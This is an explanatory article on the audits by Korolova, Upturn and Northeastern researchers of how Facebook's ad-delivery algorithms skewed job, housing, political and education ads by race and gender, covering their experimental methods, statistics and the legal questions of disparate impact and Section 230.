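# Aleksandra Korolova's work with Upturn and Northeastern University on discrimination in ad delivery

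## The partners and the question they chose

In 2019 the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova, then at the University of Southern California, published a study of Facebook's advertising system with Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University in Boston and Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. Their paper, *Discrimination through Optimization*, reported that Facebook's own algorithms could skew the delivery of job and housing ads by race and gender even when the advertiser had targeted everyone alike.

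Most of the group went on to study political ads. Korolova has since moved to Princeton University. Upturn has returned to the subject with *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer meant to help legal advocates and enforcement agencies challenge such discrimination.

### Targeting, delivery and the auction

A Facebook ad passes through two stages. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see the ad, such as all adults in Ohio or everyone on a list of past customers. In ad delivery, Facebook chooses which of the eligible users see it. Few advertisers can afford to reach everyone eligible, so Facebook's choice matters a great deal. Upturn (2018) gave an example in a court brief. In June 2018, it paid for a bus driver job ad and made every US user over 18 eligible, more than 200 million people. The ad reached about 10,200 of them, 80 percent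 of whom were men.

When an ad space opens in someone's feed, Facebook holds an auction among the ads that person is eligible to see. Advertisers typically set a budget and an objective, such as views, clicks or sales, and Facebook bids on their behalf. According to the Facebook documentation that Ali and colleagues quote, the space goes to the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the bid, the estimated action rate (roughly, how likely people are to do what the advertiser wants) and the quality of the ad. An ad can therefore win without the highest bid. In 2019 Facebook's measure of quality included a prediction of how useful a given user would find the ad. In his doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, Ali (2023) quotes a later definition in which the estimated action rate is a prediction about a particular person. Facebook apparently changed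 the labels, but both versions of the auction used a prediction about the individual user.

Suppose, for example, that a trucking firm and a hospital each offer a dollar per click, and Facebook predicts that a certain woman has a 1 percent chance of clicking on the trucking job and a 2 percent chance of clicking on the nursing job. Showing her the trucking ad is worth one cent on average, and showing her the nursing ad is worth two. The trucking firm would have to double its bid to match that. Facebook's real calculation has more parts, and the company has not documented it well, but in this way it can show an ad less often to a group that no one chose to exclude. Facebook itself told advertisers in a 2016 help page, which Upturn found in the Internet Archive, that if men produced more and cheaper results than women, the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men.

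Prices can have a similar effect even without predictions about relevance. If other advertisers compete harder for women than for men, an advertiser with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women and end up with a mostly male audience. Any outside test of Facebook's role therefore has to separate the effects of the platform's predictions from those of the market.

### Skew, discrimination and the law

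The authors use "skew" to mean a difference in racial or gender make-up between the audiences reached by ads with the same targeting, budget and timing. An audience that is 80 percent male does not show skew on its own, because more men than women may have been online that week, or women may have cost more to reach. Upturn's bus driver test had no second ad for comparison, so it illustrated the suspicion but did not establish it.

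Skew is also not the same as discrimination, and Ali and colleagues do not call it wrong in itself. A cosmetics ad that goes mostly to women may reinforce a stereotype, but it is unlikely to break any law. US federal law does prohibit discrimination in how companies market housing, employment and credit, but even for those ads they write only that the skew is "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense". They were a little less consistent in the paper's subtitle, which changed from "skewed outcomes" in the April 2019 preprint to "biased outcomes" in the version published that November.

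The legal idea closest to their findings is disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral has unequal effects that are unjustified. Some civil rights laws forbid it without proof of intent, which suits a case where nobody told an algorithm to prefer men. Whether a skew is unjustified is still open to argument, though, and measuring the skew cannot settle it.

A plaintiff also had to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet platforms from liability for content that others supply. Facebook relied on it in *Onuoha v. Facebook*, a federal case in California over housing ads, arguing that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". A platform can lose this protection if it helped to develop the content and contributed materially to its illegality. A federal appeals court applied that exception to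 a website for finding roommates in 2008, but MediaPost noted in *Facebook Responsible For Illegal Ads* that it was unclear how far the exception reached.

In *Section 230 should not fully immunize Facebook's Ad Platform*, Rieke, Koepke and Bogen summarise the brief they wrote for Upturn in that case. The brief argued that Facebook itself takes part in both targeting and delivery. On delivery, it made two arguments. The first was that the text of a housing ad may be lawful and the wrong lies in Facebook's own conduct in steering the ad away from protected groups, so Section 230 does not apply. The fallback was that steering ads by users' traits counts as developing content, much as the roommate site had done. The first argument seems cleaner because it does not need "content" to cover the choice of an audience. However, an earlier ruling, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, had held that a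 site keeps its immunity when neutral algorithms lead users to unlawful material. Upturn answered that the material in *Dyroff* was itself unlawful, whereas the content of the ads was irrelevant here.

Federal prosecutors took a similar side. On November 16, 2018, the day Upturn filed, they submitted a statement arguing that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to support a claim of housing discrimination, according to the Department of Justice's page on *Onuoha v. Facebook (N.D. Cal.)*. In their 2019 study, Ali and colleagues wrote that courts had still not directly considered how ad delivery affects immunity.

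### What each side had already done

Korolova had been studying Facebook's ad system for almost a decade. As a doctoral student at Stanford, she showed in *Privacy violations using microtargeted ads* (Korolova, 2010) that an advertiser could use the system to learn private facts about Facebook's users. When the paper won a privacy research award, ITBusiness.ca explained that an advertiser could work out someone's sexual orientation by choosing an age, gender, location and other details that together singled out that person. Korolova sent her findings to Facebook in July 2010, and the company responded promptly.

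Eight years later, Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) described three further weaknesses in *Facebook's Advertising Platform*. The first let anyone who knew a person's email address or phone number learn what Facebook had inferred about that person's income, relationships or hobbies. Facebook fixed it and paid a $2,000 bounty. The second let an attacker get around the rule that a customer list must contain at least 20 people. The attacker filled 19 places with people who blocked ads or never logged in, so the ad reached only the twentieth. Google's minimum at the time was 1,000. Facebook replied that the system was working as designed. The third let an advertiser target a single house or clinic by combining circles of included and excluded territory. Facebook closed that report without a fix.

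These were mostly privacy studies, but they came close to the later question. Faizullabhoy and Korolova warned that precise location targeting made it cheap to single out marginalised groups, and Ali and colleagues cite their work as evidence that advertisers could use location to exclude people. The later work also kept Korolova's method of studying Facebook from outside, by using its advertising tools as any customer could and examining the results. In 2018, according to a news extract on her page *In the press*, she reported that she still saw ads aimed at people near her home in Santa Monica after switching off every location setting she could find.

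At Northeastern, Mislove had co-written many measurement studies of Facebook, covering its ad auctions, its use of personal data and the explanations it gives users for the ads they see. He and his co-authors found those explanations incomplete and at times misleading. The most relevant study was *On the Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018), by Till Speicher, Ali, Mislove and others. It showed that advertisers could still exclude people by race after Facebook had banned some of the obvious options, for example by uploading a chosen list of names. It also found that Lookalike Audiences, a Facebook tool that finds users similar to those on an advertiser's list, tended to reproduce the list's gender, age and ethnic makeup. Ali was Mislove's doctoral student, and in his thesis he describes Sapiezynski as his closest collaborator and an informal advisor. Sapiezynski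 had worked with Mislove on how Facebook obtained personal data and how accurate the data was.

Upturn came to the subject from advocacy. David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded it in 2011 as a consulting firm for nonprofits and foundations, and it became a nonprofit itself in 2017, according to Upturn's own history. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search* lists a $750,000 grant that year and describes a staff with expertise in computer science, engineering, law and public policy. Another funder, Luminate, credits Upturn with leading major platforms to ban ads for payday loans and to tighten their rules against discriminatory ads. Ahmed makes this claim in *Promoting equity and justice in digital technology* while explaining Luminate's own grant, so it is probably somewhat generous. The evidence is firmer for Upturn's influence in 2016, when it urged Facebook to detect housing, credit and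 job ads automatically and Facebook acknowledged the group's feedback in announcing such a system. Rieke and Bogen's report *Leveling the platform* (2018) then called for "real transparency" about paid messages on Facebook.

### From targeting to delivery

Public debate at the time was mostly about how advertisers targeted their ads. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". In March 2019 Facebook agreed, in settling several lawsuits, to remove age, gender and ZIP code targeting from housing, job and credit ads. Wired, in coverage that Korolova excerpts, reported that both the complaints and the company's responses had focused primarily on targeting. Restricting targeting does not address delivery, and Ali and colleagues point out that it may even increase delivery's influence, because advertisers who cannot narrow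 their audience leave Facebook a larger pool to choose from.

A few researchers had already studied delivery. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran ads for careers in science and technology and found that they went to more men than women, although Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. Amit Datta and colleagues had found in 2015 that Google showed women fewer ads for high-paying jobs, and in 2018 a group including Datta considered how discrimination might enter through targeting or delivery and who might be liable for it. Before 2019 there was evidence that delivery was lopsided, but the platform's own part in it, as opposed to advertisers' choices or the price of reaching women, was still a hypothesis. When the US housing department sued Facebook in March 2019, the company made use of that uncertainty, saying the agency had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery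 systems created discrimination.

Initial experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn, "inspired this research", according to the paper's acknowledgments, which do not describe the experiments. They may have included the bus driver ad test of June 2018. The brief that reports that test also thanks Masuga for research assistance, but it thanks two other people in the same sentence and attributes the test only to Upturn, so the connection is unproven.

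The partners do not appear to have published any account of how they met or divided the work. One early link between their research is Upturn's brief of November 2018, which cites the study by Speicher, Ali, Mislove and others on discriminatory targeting. According to a note on the 2019 paper, Ali and Sapiezynski contributed equally; the other four names are in alphabetical order. Upturn's website lists the same paper, *Discrimination Through Optimization*, with its own staff first, as the work of Rieke, Bogen and colleagues. In his thesis, Ali describes himself as designing the methods and running the ad campaigns, as a thesis requires, but adds that he did large parts of the work with collaborators. He thanks Korolova, Rieke and Bogen for their contributions without saying what these were. The record supports a leading role for Ali and Sapiezynski but does not show who did the rest.

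### Funding and ethics review

The Data Transparency Lab and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) each funded part of the research, and Korolova did some of her work while visiting the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. The 2019 paper does not identify which funding paid for the ads. On a poster about the later political study, *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, the researchers stated that they had not used their NSF grant to buy ads.

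Northeastern's Institutional Review Board, which reviews research on people, classed the study as exempt because it did not involve human subjects directly and computed only aggregate statistics. The application number, 18-11-13, appears to give the year and month followed by a serial number, a pattern that also fits two later applications in Ali's thesis. If so, the board received the proposal in November 2018, the same month Upturn filed its brief with the court.

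The exemption did not resolve the problem that a study of this kind may itself cause some of the unequal exposure it sets out to measure. Ali and colleagues never used discriminatory targeting, and every ad led to a real website on the advertised subject. They ran most of their ads on entertainment and lifestyle topics, where skew has no legal significance, and ran job and housing ads only to check whether the same effects appeared there.

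## How the 2019 study isolated the platform's role

Facebook gave the researchers no access to its algorithms, its user data or other advertisers' bids. They could only buy ads and read the statistics that any customer receives. Their study was therefore a black-box audit, in which the auditor varies a system's inputs and measures its outputs without seeing how it works inside. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads in dozens of campaigns, and Facebook showed the ads millions of times. The investigation lasted six months, according to Northeastern University.

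### Comparing ads with each other

The researchers ran two or more ads at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget and bidding strategy. The ads differed in one feature, such as the image, or in some tests in the whole ad creative (the headline, text and image). If other advertisers were paying more to reach women that day, Facebook could show both a lumberjack ad and a taxi driver ad mostly to men. But the two ads would face the same competitors, so if Facebook ignored what they were about, their audiences should have roughly the same make-up. A clear difference between the audiences therefore points to Facebook's treatment of the content.

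For most of the ads, the researchers set a budget of $20 a day, chose link clicks as the objective and ran the ad for about six hours. They collected delivery statistics every two minutes, broken down by age, gender or location. They measured reach (the number of different users who saw an ad) rather than impressions, so a person who saw an ad five times counted once.

Ads that share an audience compete with each other. To avoid this where they could, Ali and colleagues generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers each and uploaded them as customer lists. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list, giving the researchers separate but similar audiences. They also repeated some experiments with every adult US user eligible and saw equivalent skews, so competition among their own ads probably had little effect on the results.

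### Inferring race from location

Facebook tells advertisers the gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's name, address and race. They used only voters recorded as white or Black, who made up 93 percent of about 7.6 million records. Facebook reports location by media market, a group of counties that receive similar television and radio broadcasts, so the researchers built audiences in which a person's market revealed their race.

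Audience A combined 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham markets with 400,000 Black voters from markets around Charlotte, Greensboro and two cities called Greenville. Audience B reversed this, with Black voters from the first set of markets and white voters from the second. No voter was in both audiences. Audience C followed the same pattern as A but had about 900,000 voters of each race.

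In an example with invented numbers, an ad for apartments runs on audience A and reaches 1,000 people. Facebook reports that 540 were in the Raleigh group of markets, 360 in the Charlotte group and 100 elsewhere. In audience A, the 540 should be white and the 360 Black. The race of the other 100 is unknown, so they are excluded, and the estimated white share is 540 out of 900, or 60 percent. A second ad runs alongside the first and reaches 315 people in the Raleigh group, 585 in the Charlotte group and 100 elsewhere, so its estimated white share is 35 percent. The skew between the two ads is 25 percentage points.

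In the real experiments, about 10 percent of delivery fell outside the chosen markets, perhaps because people were travelling or had moved. The first preprint wrongly put this at 40 to 50 percent. The 10 percent cannot explain a difference as large as the one in the example. Even if all 100 missing people were Black for the first ad and white for the second, the white shares would still differ, at 54 and 41.5 percent. Ali and colleagues also found that the fraction outside the markets stayed about the same whatever they advertised, so it is unlikely to have favoured one ad over another.

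Reversing the audience shows whether location, rather than race, explains the result. The first ad might have done well in Raleigh because people there want apartments, whatever their race. The Raleigh viewers in audience B are Black, so a purely local preference that made the first ad's viewers 60 percent white would make the second's 40 percent white, and the two runs would average 50 percent. If the second ad's viewers were also 60 percent white, a local preference could not be the reason.

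To check that a difference was not due to chance, the researchers used a standard test for two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the white (or male) shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share in both audiences combined. The researchers required a Z of at least 2.576, which chance alone would produce about 1 percent of the time. In the invented example, Z is about 10.6.

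They also gave a 99 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for each share. An outside reader, Martin Goodson, found errors in these intervals after the preprint appeared. Some intervals extended below zero, which is impossible for a share of an audience. The authors switched to a method that keeps the interval between 0 and 1, and none of their conclusions changed.

### Budgets, images and predictions

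The first experiment kept the ad and the target audience fixed and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Lambrecht and Tucker had suggested that their ads for science careers reached fewer women because women cost more to reach. The results fit that explanation. Men made up over 55 percent of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when all US users were eligible and −0.73 for the phone-number audiences. The experiment showed that an advertiser's budget alone can change the gender balance of the people who see an ad, so Ali and colleagues held budgets constant in every later comparison. They did not directly measure the price of reaching women.

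Next they varied the content, using one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics. When the ads had only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48 percent male and the cosmetics ad's was 40 percent male. Adding the text or the headline made little difference, but when they added the image, the audiences became 91 percent male for the bodybuilding ad and 5 percent male for the cosmetics ad. Mislove told Northeastern University that the strength of the effect surprised him: "In science, you hardly ever see something that obvious".

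The ad's text also affected who saw it. When the researchers paired the bodybuilding image with the cosmetics text, the audience was split almost evenly between men and women. The ad with the cosmetics image and the bodybuilding text still went mostly to women.

These results show that an ad's content affects who sees it, but not how. The skew was present from the start of delivery, which counts against the possibility that Facebook first showed each ad to a mixed audience and then adjusted based on who clicked. If it had, the skew would largely reflect how users responded to the ad. In a further test, the researchers let the two ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped their images. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

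One experiment removed users' reactions to the images as a factor. The researchers chose five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was 98 percent transparent. (Facebook rejected fully transparent images as duplicates.) The copies looked like blank white squares to a person, but the image data was still in the file. The researchers first showed the ads to themselves to confirm that the copies appeared white. They then ran the ten originals, the ten copies and five truly blank images with the same headline, text and link.

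Facebook delivered the invisible images much as it delivered the visible ones. With all US users eligible, ads with the masculine images reached audiences that were about 58 percent male, compared with 44 percent for the feminine images. In the smaller phone-number audiences, the gap was only about four points, though still statistically significant. People cannot respond differently to pictures they cannot see, so Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook was classifying images automatically and using the results to steer ads. They did not know how the classifier worked, or whether it used the original file or faint traces left in the white square. The software may well have learned from how people reacted to earlier ads, so the experiment rules out reactions to these images as the cause of the skew, but not the influence of past behaviour.

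### Jobs and housing

The researchers then turned to more realistic ads, starting with music. In audience C, 45 percent of the people who saw an ad for a list of the year's best albums were white. The figure was 80 percent for a list of country albums and 13 percent for hip-hop. Ali and colleagues accepted that this could be Facebook's relevance system "working as intended", if tastes in music really differ that much.

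They advertised eleven types of job with the same targeting and budget. Each had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. Taking the five versions together, the most skewed results were:

| Job advertised | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 72% white, 90% male |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 75% Black, over 65% female |

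Comparing each pair of jobs takes 55 tests for gender and 55 for race. With so many tests, a few differences will look significant by chance, so the authors applied a much stricter threshold. Most of the differences still met it.

The gender results seem stronger to me than the racial ones, because all the job ads ran on audience C. Every white person in that audience came from the Raleigh group of markets and every Black person from the Charlotte group, so a regional difference in interest in lumber work, for example, would look like a racial skew. I find it hard to believe that region alone explains a gap between 72 percent white and 75 percent Black, but the job experiment does not rule out that it contributed.

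The housing experiment does deal with this problem by running each ad on both A and B. The ads offered cheap or luxury homes to rent or buy, and a baseline ad linked to Google. The audience for luxury rentals was over 72 percent Black, about the same as for the baseline, while the audience for cheap houses to buy was 51 percent Black. The audiences differed little by gender. Because even the baseline ad reached a mostly Black audience, the evidence of skew is the difference between the ads' audiences.

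The Economist's April 2019 article *Facebook’s ad system seems to discriminate by race and gender* gave other housing figures. It reported that an ad for cheap houses reached an audience that was 85 percent white when it pictured white families and about 73 percent white when it pictured Black families. These figures came from the first preprint and do not appear in the final paper. In their list of corrections, the researchers do not explain why and say only that reviewers asked for changes, so the final paper's figures are the ones to use.

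Ali and colleagues measured only the delivery of their own ads, and they cautioned that another lumber ad might reach a different audience. They could not say which features of the job and housing ads caused the skew, or how Facebook delivers such ads in general. They also left out people of other races and those whom Facebook did not report as male or female. Still, they thought that so much skew in a small set of ads "strongly suggests" that real employers' and landlords' ads are affected too. It seems reasonable to infer that the problem exists, but the results don't show how common it is.

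### Facebook's response and the question of relevance

Facebook did not contest the results. Its spokeswoman Elisabeth Diana told The Economist that the company had already changed its targeting tools and had "been looking at our ad-delivery system" with academics and civil rights experts. The magazine concluded that Facebook appeared to accept the findings. All six outside experts the magazine consulted thought the paper was sound. Wired also noted that Facebook had not disputed the findings in its statements to other publications. The company asked the researchers for one change, and their charts now give the "estimated" share of white users.

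A more substantial defence is that Facebook shows people ads that are relevant to them. A Facebook spokesman made this argument to The Intercept (2021) in response to a later audit, saying that the system used "many signals" to choose ads for people. On this view, a skewed audience is acceptable if the groups have different interests, and an advertiser who pays for clicks is unlikely to want Facebook to ignore those differences.

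The researchers had partly conceded this for music, and Mislove told Northeastern University that few people would mind if ads for women's shoes went to women. They replied that jobs and housing are different, because the law gives people special protection there and a wrong prediction means a lost opportunity. Ali and colleagues gave the example of a user who Facebook predicts won't be interested in working at a lumber yard. The user never sees the job ad, even if the employer wants to reach people like them, and neither the user nor the employer knows what happened. Someone who wants to see ads meant for a different group can pick up another newspaper or watch another television programme, but cannot easily look at another person's Facebook feed.

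The researchers also questioned what relevance means. The invisible images showed that the skew could come from Facebook's estimate of relevance, before anyone had responded to the ad. If that estimate relies on past behaviour, it may carry old inequalities forward. In Northeastern University's *Advertisers might not know it, but Facebook’s ad delivery service still discriminates* (2019), Mislove gave the example of an ad for a surgeon's job. Because most surgeons in some specialties are men, Facebook might decide that the ad is relevant mainly to men. The Intercept added that women may click on ads for secretarial jobs because those are the ads they are shown. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019) made a similar point about rental ads and minorities.

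I think the reply succeeds as an argument about fairness, but it does not show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. The experiments did not measure how many women would have clicked on the lumber ads if Facebook had shown the ads to a random sample of users. The unchanged click rates after the image swap are suggestive, but they come only from people Facebook chose to show the ads to. So Facebook could be right that fewer women would click and still be denying interested women a chance to apply.

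### What the authors wanted policymakers to do

The experiments showed that Facebook's new limits on targeting could not be enough, because the audiences were skewed even when the researchers targeted their ads neutrally. Ali and colleagues urged regulators and lawmakers to consider how civil rights law applies to ad delivery as well.

The researchers also thought the results could weaken Facebook's defence under Section 230. They called the company's argument in *Onuoha*, that responsibility lay wholly with advertisers, "misleading", because the advertiser in their tests had asked for a broad audience and Facebook's software had chosen a narrower one. The study could not settle whether a court would count that narrowing as a material contribution to illegal conduct. They warned that advertisers might also face liability for skew they had not chosen and might not be able to see.

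The researchers were less sure about the remedy. Facebook could turn off its predictions for some ads and show them to a random sample of the eligible users, or move job and housing ads into a separate listing service that people search for themselves. It could let advertisers set their own demographic goals, where the law allows, or build a fairness requirement into the algorithm. Turning off the predictions would not remove the effect of prices, as the budget experiment had shown. Mislove told Northeastern University that he did not know how to fix that without giving up such ads, and called it "very much an open problem".

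The researchers also asked for more data on how platforms deliver real housing, job and credit ads. They had to buy their own ads because Facebook's disclosures were too limited for outsiders to study ad delivery.

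## What the later audits added

In December 2019, a month after the final version of the first study came out, members of the group posted two more studies, one on political ads and the other on a remedy that Facebook had just adopted. Korolova later studied job and education ads with other colleagues, and those studies came closer to showing what a plaintiff would have to prove.

### Political ads

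Ali, Sapiezynski, Korolova, Mislove and Rieke, the 2019 team without Bogen, wrote the political study, *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, published in final form in 2021. They registered as political advertisers and spent over $13,000, mostly on copies of ads by Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, who at the time had each spent more on Facebook than any other major candidate in his party.

The researchers first reused the North Carolina design of the race experiments, with party registration in place of race. About 69 percent of the people who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 39 percent for the Trump ad. A neutral ad about voting, reported only in the preprint of *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, reached an audience that was 47 percent Democratic. When the researchers used lists of political donors instead of voters, they found no significant difference. They guessed that Facebook knew too little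 about the donors to predict their politics.

These ads looked different to users, and the researchers had asked Facebook to find people who would click, so users' reactions could have caused some of the skew. To rule this out, the researchers used the fact that Facebook's software visits the page an ad links to. They made copies of an ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote. When a request for the linked page came from one of Facebook's internet addresses, the researchers' server returned the Trump campaign's page for one copy and the Sanders campaign's page for another. Anyone else who clicked went to a government page about registering to vote. The ads therefore looked identical to users but appeared to Facebook's software to promote rival candidates.

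Facebook still showed the "Sanders" copy to a more liberal audience than the "Trump" copy. It also charged about 1.4 times as much to show 1,000 conservatives the "Sanders" copy as the "Trump" copy, and the ratio was the same in reverse among liberals. The first study had already shown, using transparent images, that predictions alone could skew an audience by gender, and this experiment showed that they could also affect the price. The size of the price difference is less certain, because the test ran for two days on about 3,000 people of each leaning in one city. The preprint, which calculated the difference another way, gave ratios of 1.5 and 1.2.

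A larger test used real campaign ads for a week, with over 30,000 people in each audience. The researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible and limited each ad to one showing per person per week, so that Facebook would have to keep finding new viewers. On the first day, the Trump ad reached 7,588 conservatives at $10.98 per thousand impressions, while the Sanders ad reached 4,772 at $15.39. By the end of the week, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964. Reaching a thousand liberals cost about $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad.

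The gap among liberals is wider than in the flag experiment, while the first-day gap among conservatives is about the same. Reactions may explain part of the extra cost among liberals, since the researchers found that ads with a higher share of "likes" and "loves" cost less. But the two experiments also differed in audience, budget and running time, so comparing them does not show how much reactions added to the cost.

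The authors thought US law could do little to change how platforms deliver political ads. Broadcasters must offer candidates for the same office equal terms, but the First Amendment would probably block a similar rule for Facebook. They saw more room for laws requiring disclosure.

Their findings applied only to their own ads. A later study by other researchers, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026), uses Meta's public Ad Library and so covers real campaigns, but its authors acknowledge that observational data cannot support causal claims about the algorithm.

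### Removing gender from the inputs

If predictions about men and women cause skew, an obvious remedy is to stop giving the software people's gender. Facebook had agreed to something like this in its March 2019 settlement. For housing, job and credit ads, it replaced Lookalike Audiences with Special Ad Audiences, a version that ignored age, gender, ZIP code, religious and political views and several other profile fields. Both are targeting tools that advertisers choose to use, but Facebook's software picks the people.

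Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the change made a difference in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. Four of the authors were at Northeastern and the fifth, Rieke, was at Upturn. Korolova commented on the manuscript but was not an author. The researchers took lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men, had Facebook build a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience from each list, and ran the same ad to both. When the list was all female, women made up 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad in the Lookalike audience and 91.2 percent in the Special Ad audience. When the list was all male, men made up over 99 percent and over 95 percent, respectively.

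The bias survived because other information can indicate gender. If most people on an advertiser's list follow certain pages, and more women than men follow those pages, software that looks for people with similar habits will find mostly women without using the gender field. Removing one or two such clues would not help much, since a large system can combine hundreds of weak ones.

The evidence on race is weaker. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters in North Carolina included an estimated 62 percent of a larger group of Black voters and 12 percent of a similar group of white voters. For the ordinary Lookalike audience, the figures were 61 and 16 percent, so in this comparison the new tool's audience was at least as skewed toward Black voters as the old one's. But over 20 repetitions, Sapiezynski and colleagues found slightly less skew with the new tool. They called the results suggestive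 because they did not know the race of most people in either audience.

They also imagined an employer looking for people like its current staff, using Facebook as the example. They generated every possible fb.com address with two to five letters before the @ sign, over 12 million, and Facebook matched about 11,000 to users. Men made up 88 percent of the people who saw a job ad aimed at the Special Ad audience built from those users, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Ad delivery could add further skew. When ads for different jobs were aimed at the same random-number audience, the viewers of a supermarket job ad were 72 percent women, while those of an artificial intelligence job ad were 66 percent men.

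The researchers objected to the settlement's remedy but did not accuse Facebook of breaking the agreement. Their objection also applied to an August 2019 proposal by the US housing department, which would have protected companies from some disparate impact claims if their algorithms did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes for them. The study gave a practical example of how an algorithm could meet a standard of that sort and still produce heavily biased results.

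### Jobs with the same qualifications

Facebook had a possible legal defence for the skewed delivery of the 2019 lumber ads. If more men than women in the audience were qualified for the work, the skew might reflect qualifications, which employers may lawfully consider. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, all at the University of Southern California, designed a test to address this argument in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). Upturn was not a partner, though the researchers thank Rieke for feedback.

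The researchers chose pairs of jobs that require similar skills but have differently gendered workforces. Domino's and Instacart, for example, both use delivery drivers. According to figures they cite, 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, while over half of Instacart's were women. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, so it is only a rough guide to North Carolina, where the jobs were. Someone qualified to deliver pizza is probably also qualified to deliver groceries, so if a platform shows the Domino's ad to relatively more men, a difference in qualifications is unlikely to be the reason.

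Another pair of ads promoted software engineering jobs at Netflix, where women held 35 percent of technical jobs, and at Nvidia, where they held perhaps 14 percent. The last pair promoted sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealer. The researchers ran every pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with neutral images such as company logos, and repeated each test on three audiences. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so they inferred it from location.

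Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed in all nine comparisons, in line with the makeup of the existing workforces, while LinkedIn's was significantly skewed in only one of nine. That LinkedIn result barely passed the threshold, and the authors contradict themselves about its direction. It may well be noise, because nine tests at the 5 percent level have about a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

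The finding of no significant skew on LinkedIn is less certain than the finding of skew on Facebook. In the trials with reported counts, LinkedIn hid the location of 31 to 43 percent of viewers, which left only a few hundred usable viewers per ad. With samples of that size, a gap of less than about six to eight percentage points would not have been statistically significant, so the test may have missed a small skew on LinkedIn.

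Imana and colleagues also tested whether the skew came from the advertiser's instructions, as Facebook could have argued. Their ads, like most of those in 2019, had asked Facebook to find people likely to take some action, which men and women may do at different rates. They repeated the Facebook tests with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. Asking for applicants seems to have increased the skew, but Facebook also produced a skew without that request.

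Equally qualified people may still have different interests, and the design does not control for this. More women than men might have wanted to work for Netflix, and the experiment cannot show whether the skew came from an accurate prediction of that interest or from a stereotype. The paper argues on legal grounds that interest in a company is not a qualification, so it may not excuse the skew even if predicting it is good for business. The sales pair also seems weaker than the other two, because experience of selling cars may not count for much at a jeweller's.

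They concluded cautiously that Facebook's algorithms "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes", and noted that it was unclear whether federal employment discrimination law covers ad platforms. The measurements date from early 2021, before Facebook changed how it delivers job ads.

### Colleges and race

That change was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids to bring an ad's audience closer to the eligible population. Meta, Facebook's parent company, built it for housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department and later extended it to job and credit ads, but not education ads. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested education ads between April 2023 and April 2024. Imana and Korolova had moved to Princeton by then, and again no one from Upturn was an author.

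The researchers applied the idea behind the job pairs to race. In 2022, Black students made up 25 percent of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. The researchers paired for-profit and public colleges that were not very selective and offered part-time degrees online, so that the two opportunities would look similar to users.

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
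|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

They first used neutral ads that showed a logo or a picture of the campus, with headlines that differed only in the college's name. They ran each pair twice, reversing the locations of Black and white users the second time. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the difference was significant in five. The exception was a run of the American InterContinental pair, the two colleges whose enrolments differ least.

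The researchers then used the colleges' own ads, choosing one with a Black face for each for-profit college and one with a white face for each public college. The skew grew and was significant for all three pairs. In one comparison involving Strayer, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points. The colleges' choice of pictures contributed to the larger gaps, so the neutral ads are better evidence of Meta's own role.

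A further test involved three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. The audience for an ad from one of them, DeVry, was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's ad. The skew was in the same direction for the other two, Grand Canyon and Keiser, and was significant for two of the three universities. In the job studies, the possible harm was that women would miss opportunities because they never saw the ads. Here, it is that Black users who see more ads for such colleges may be drawn into a bad opportunity. Imana and colleagues cite research that links for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults.

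They framed the results in terms of disparate impact. As they describe the doctrine, a significant racial difference in outcomes, whatever its source, shifts the burden of justification to the platform. This suits a black-box audit well because outsiders can measure the outcome by buying ads, but only Meta has the data to explain it.

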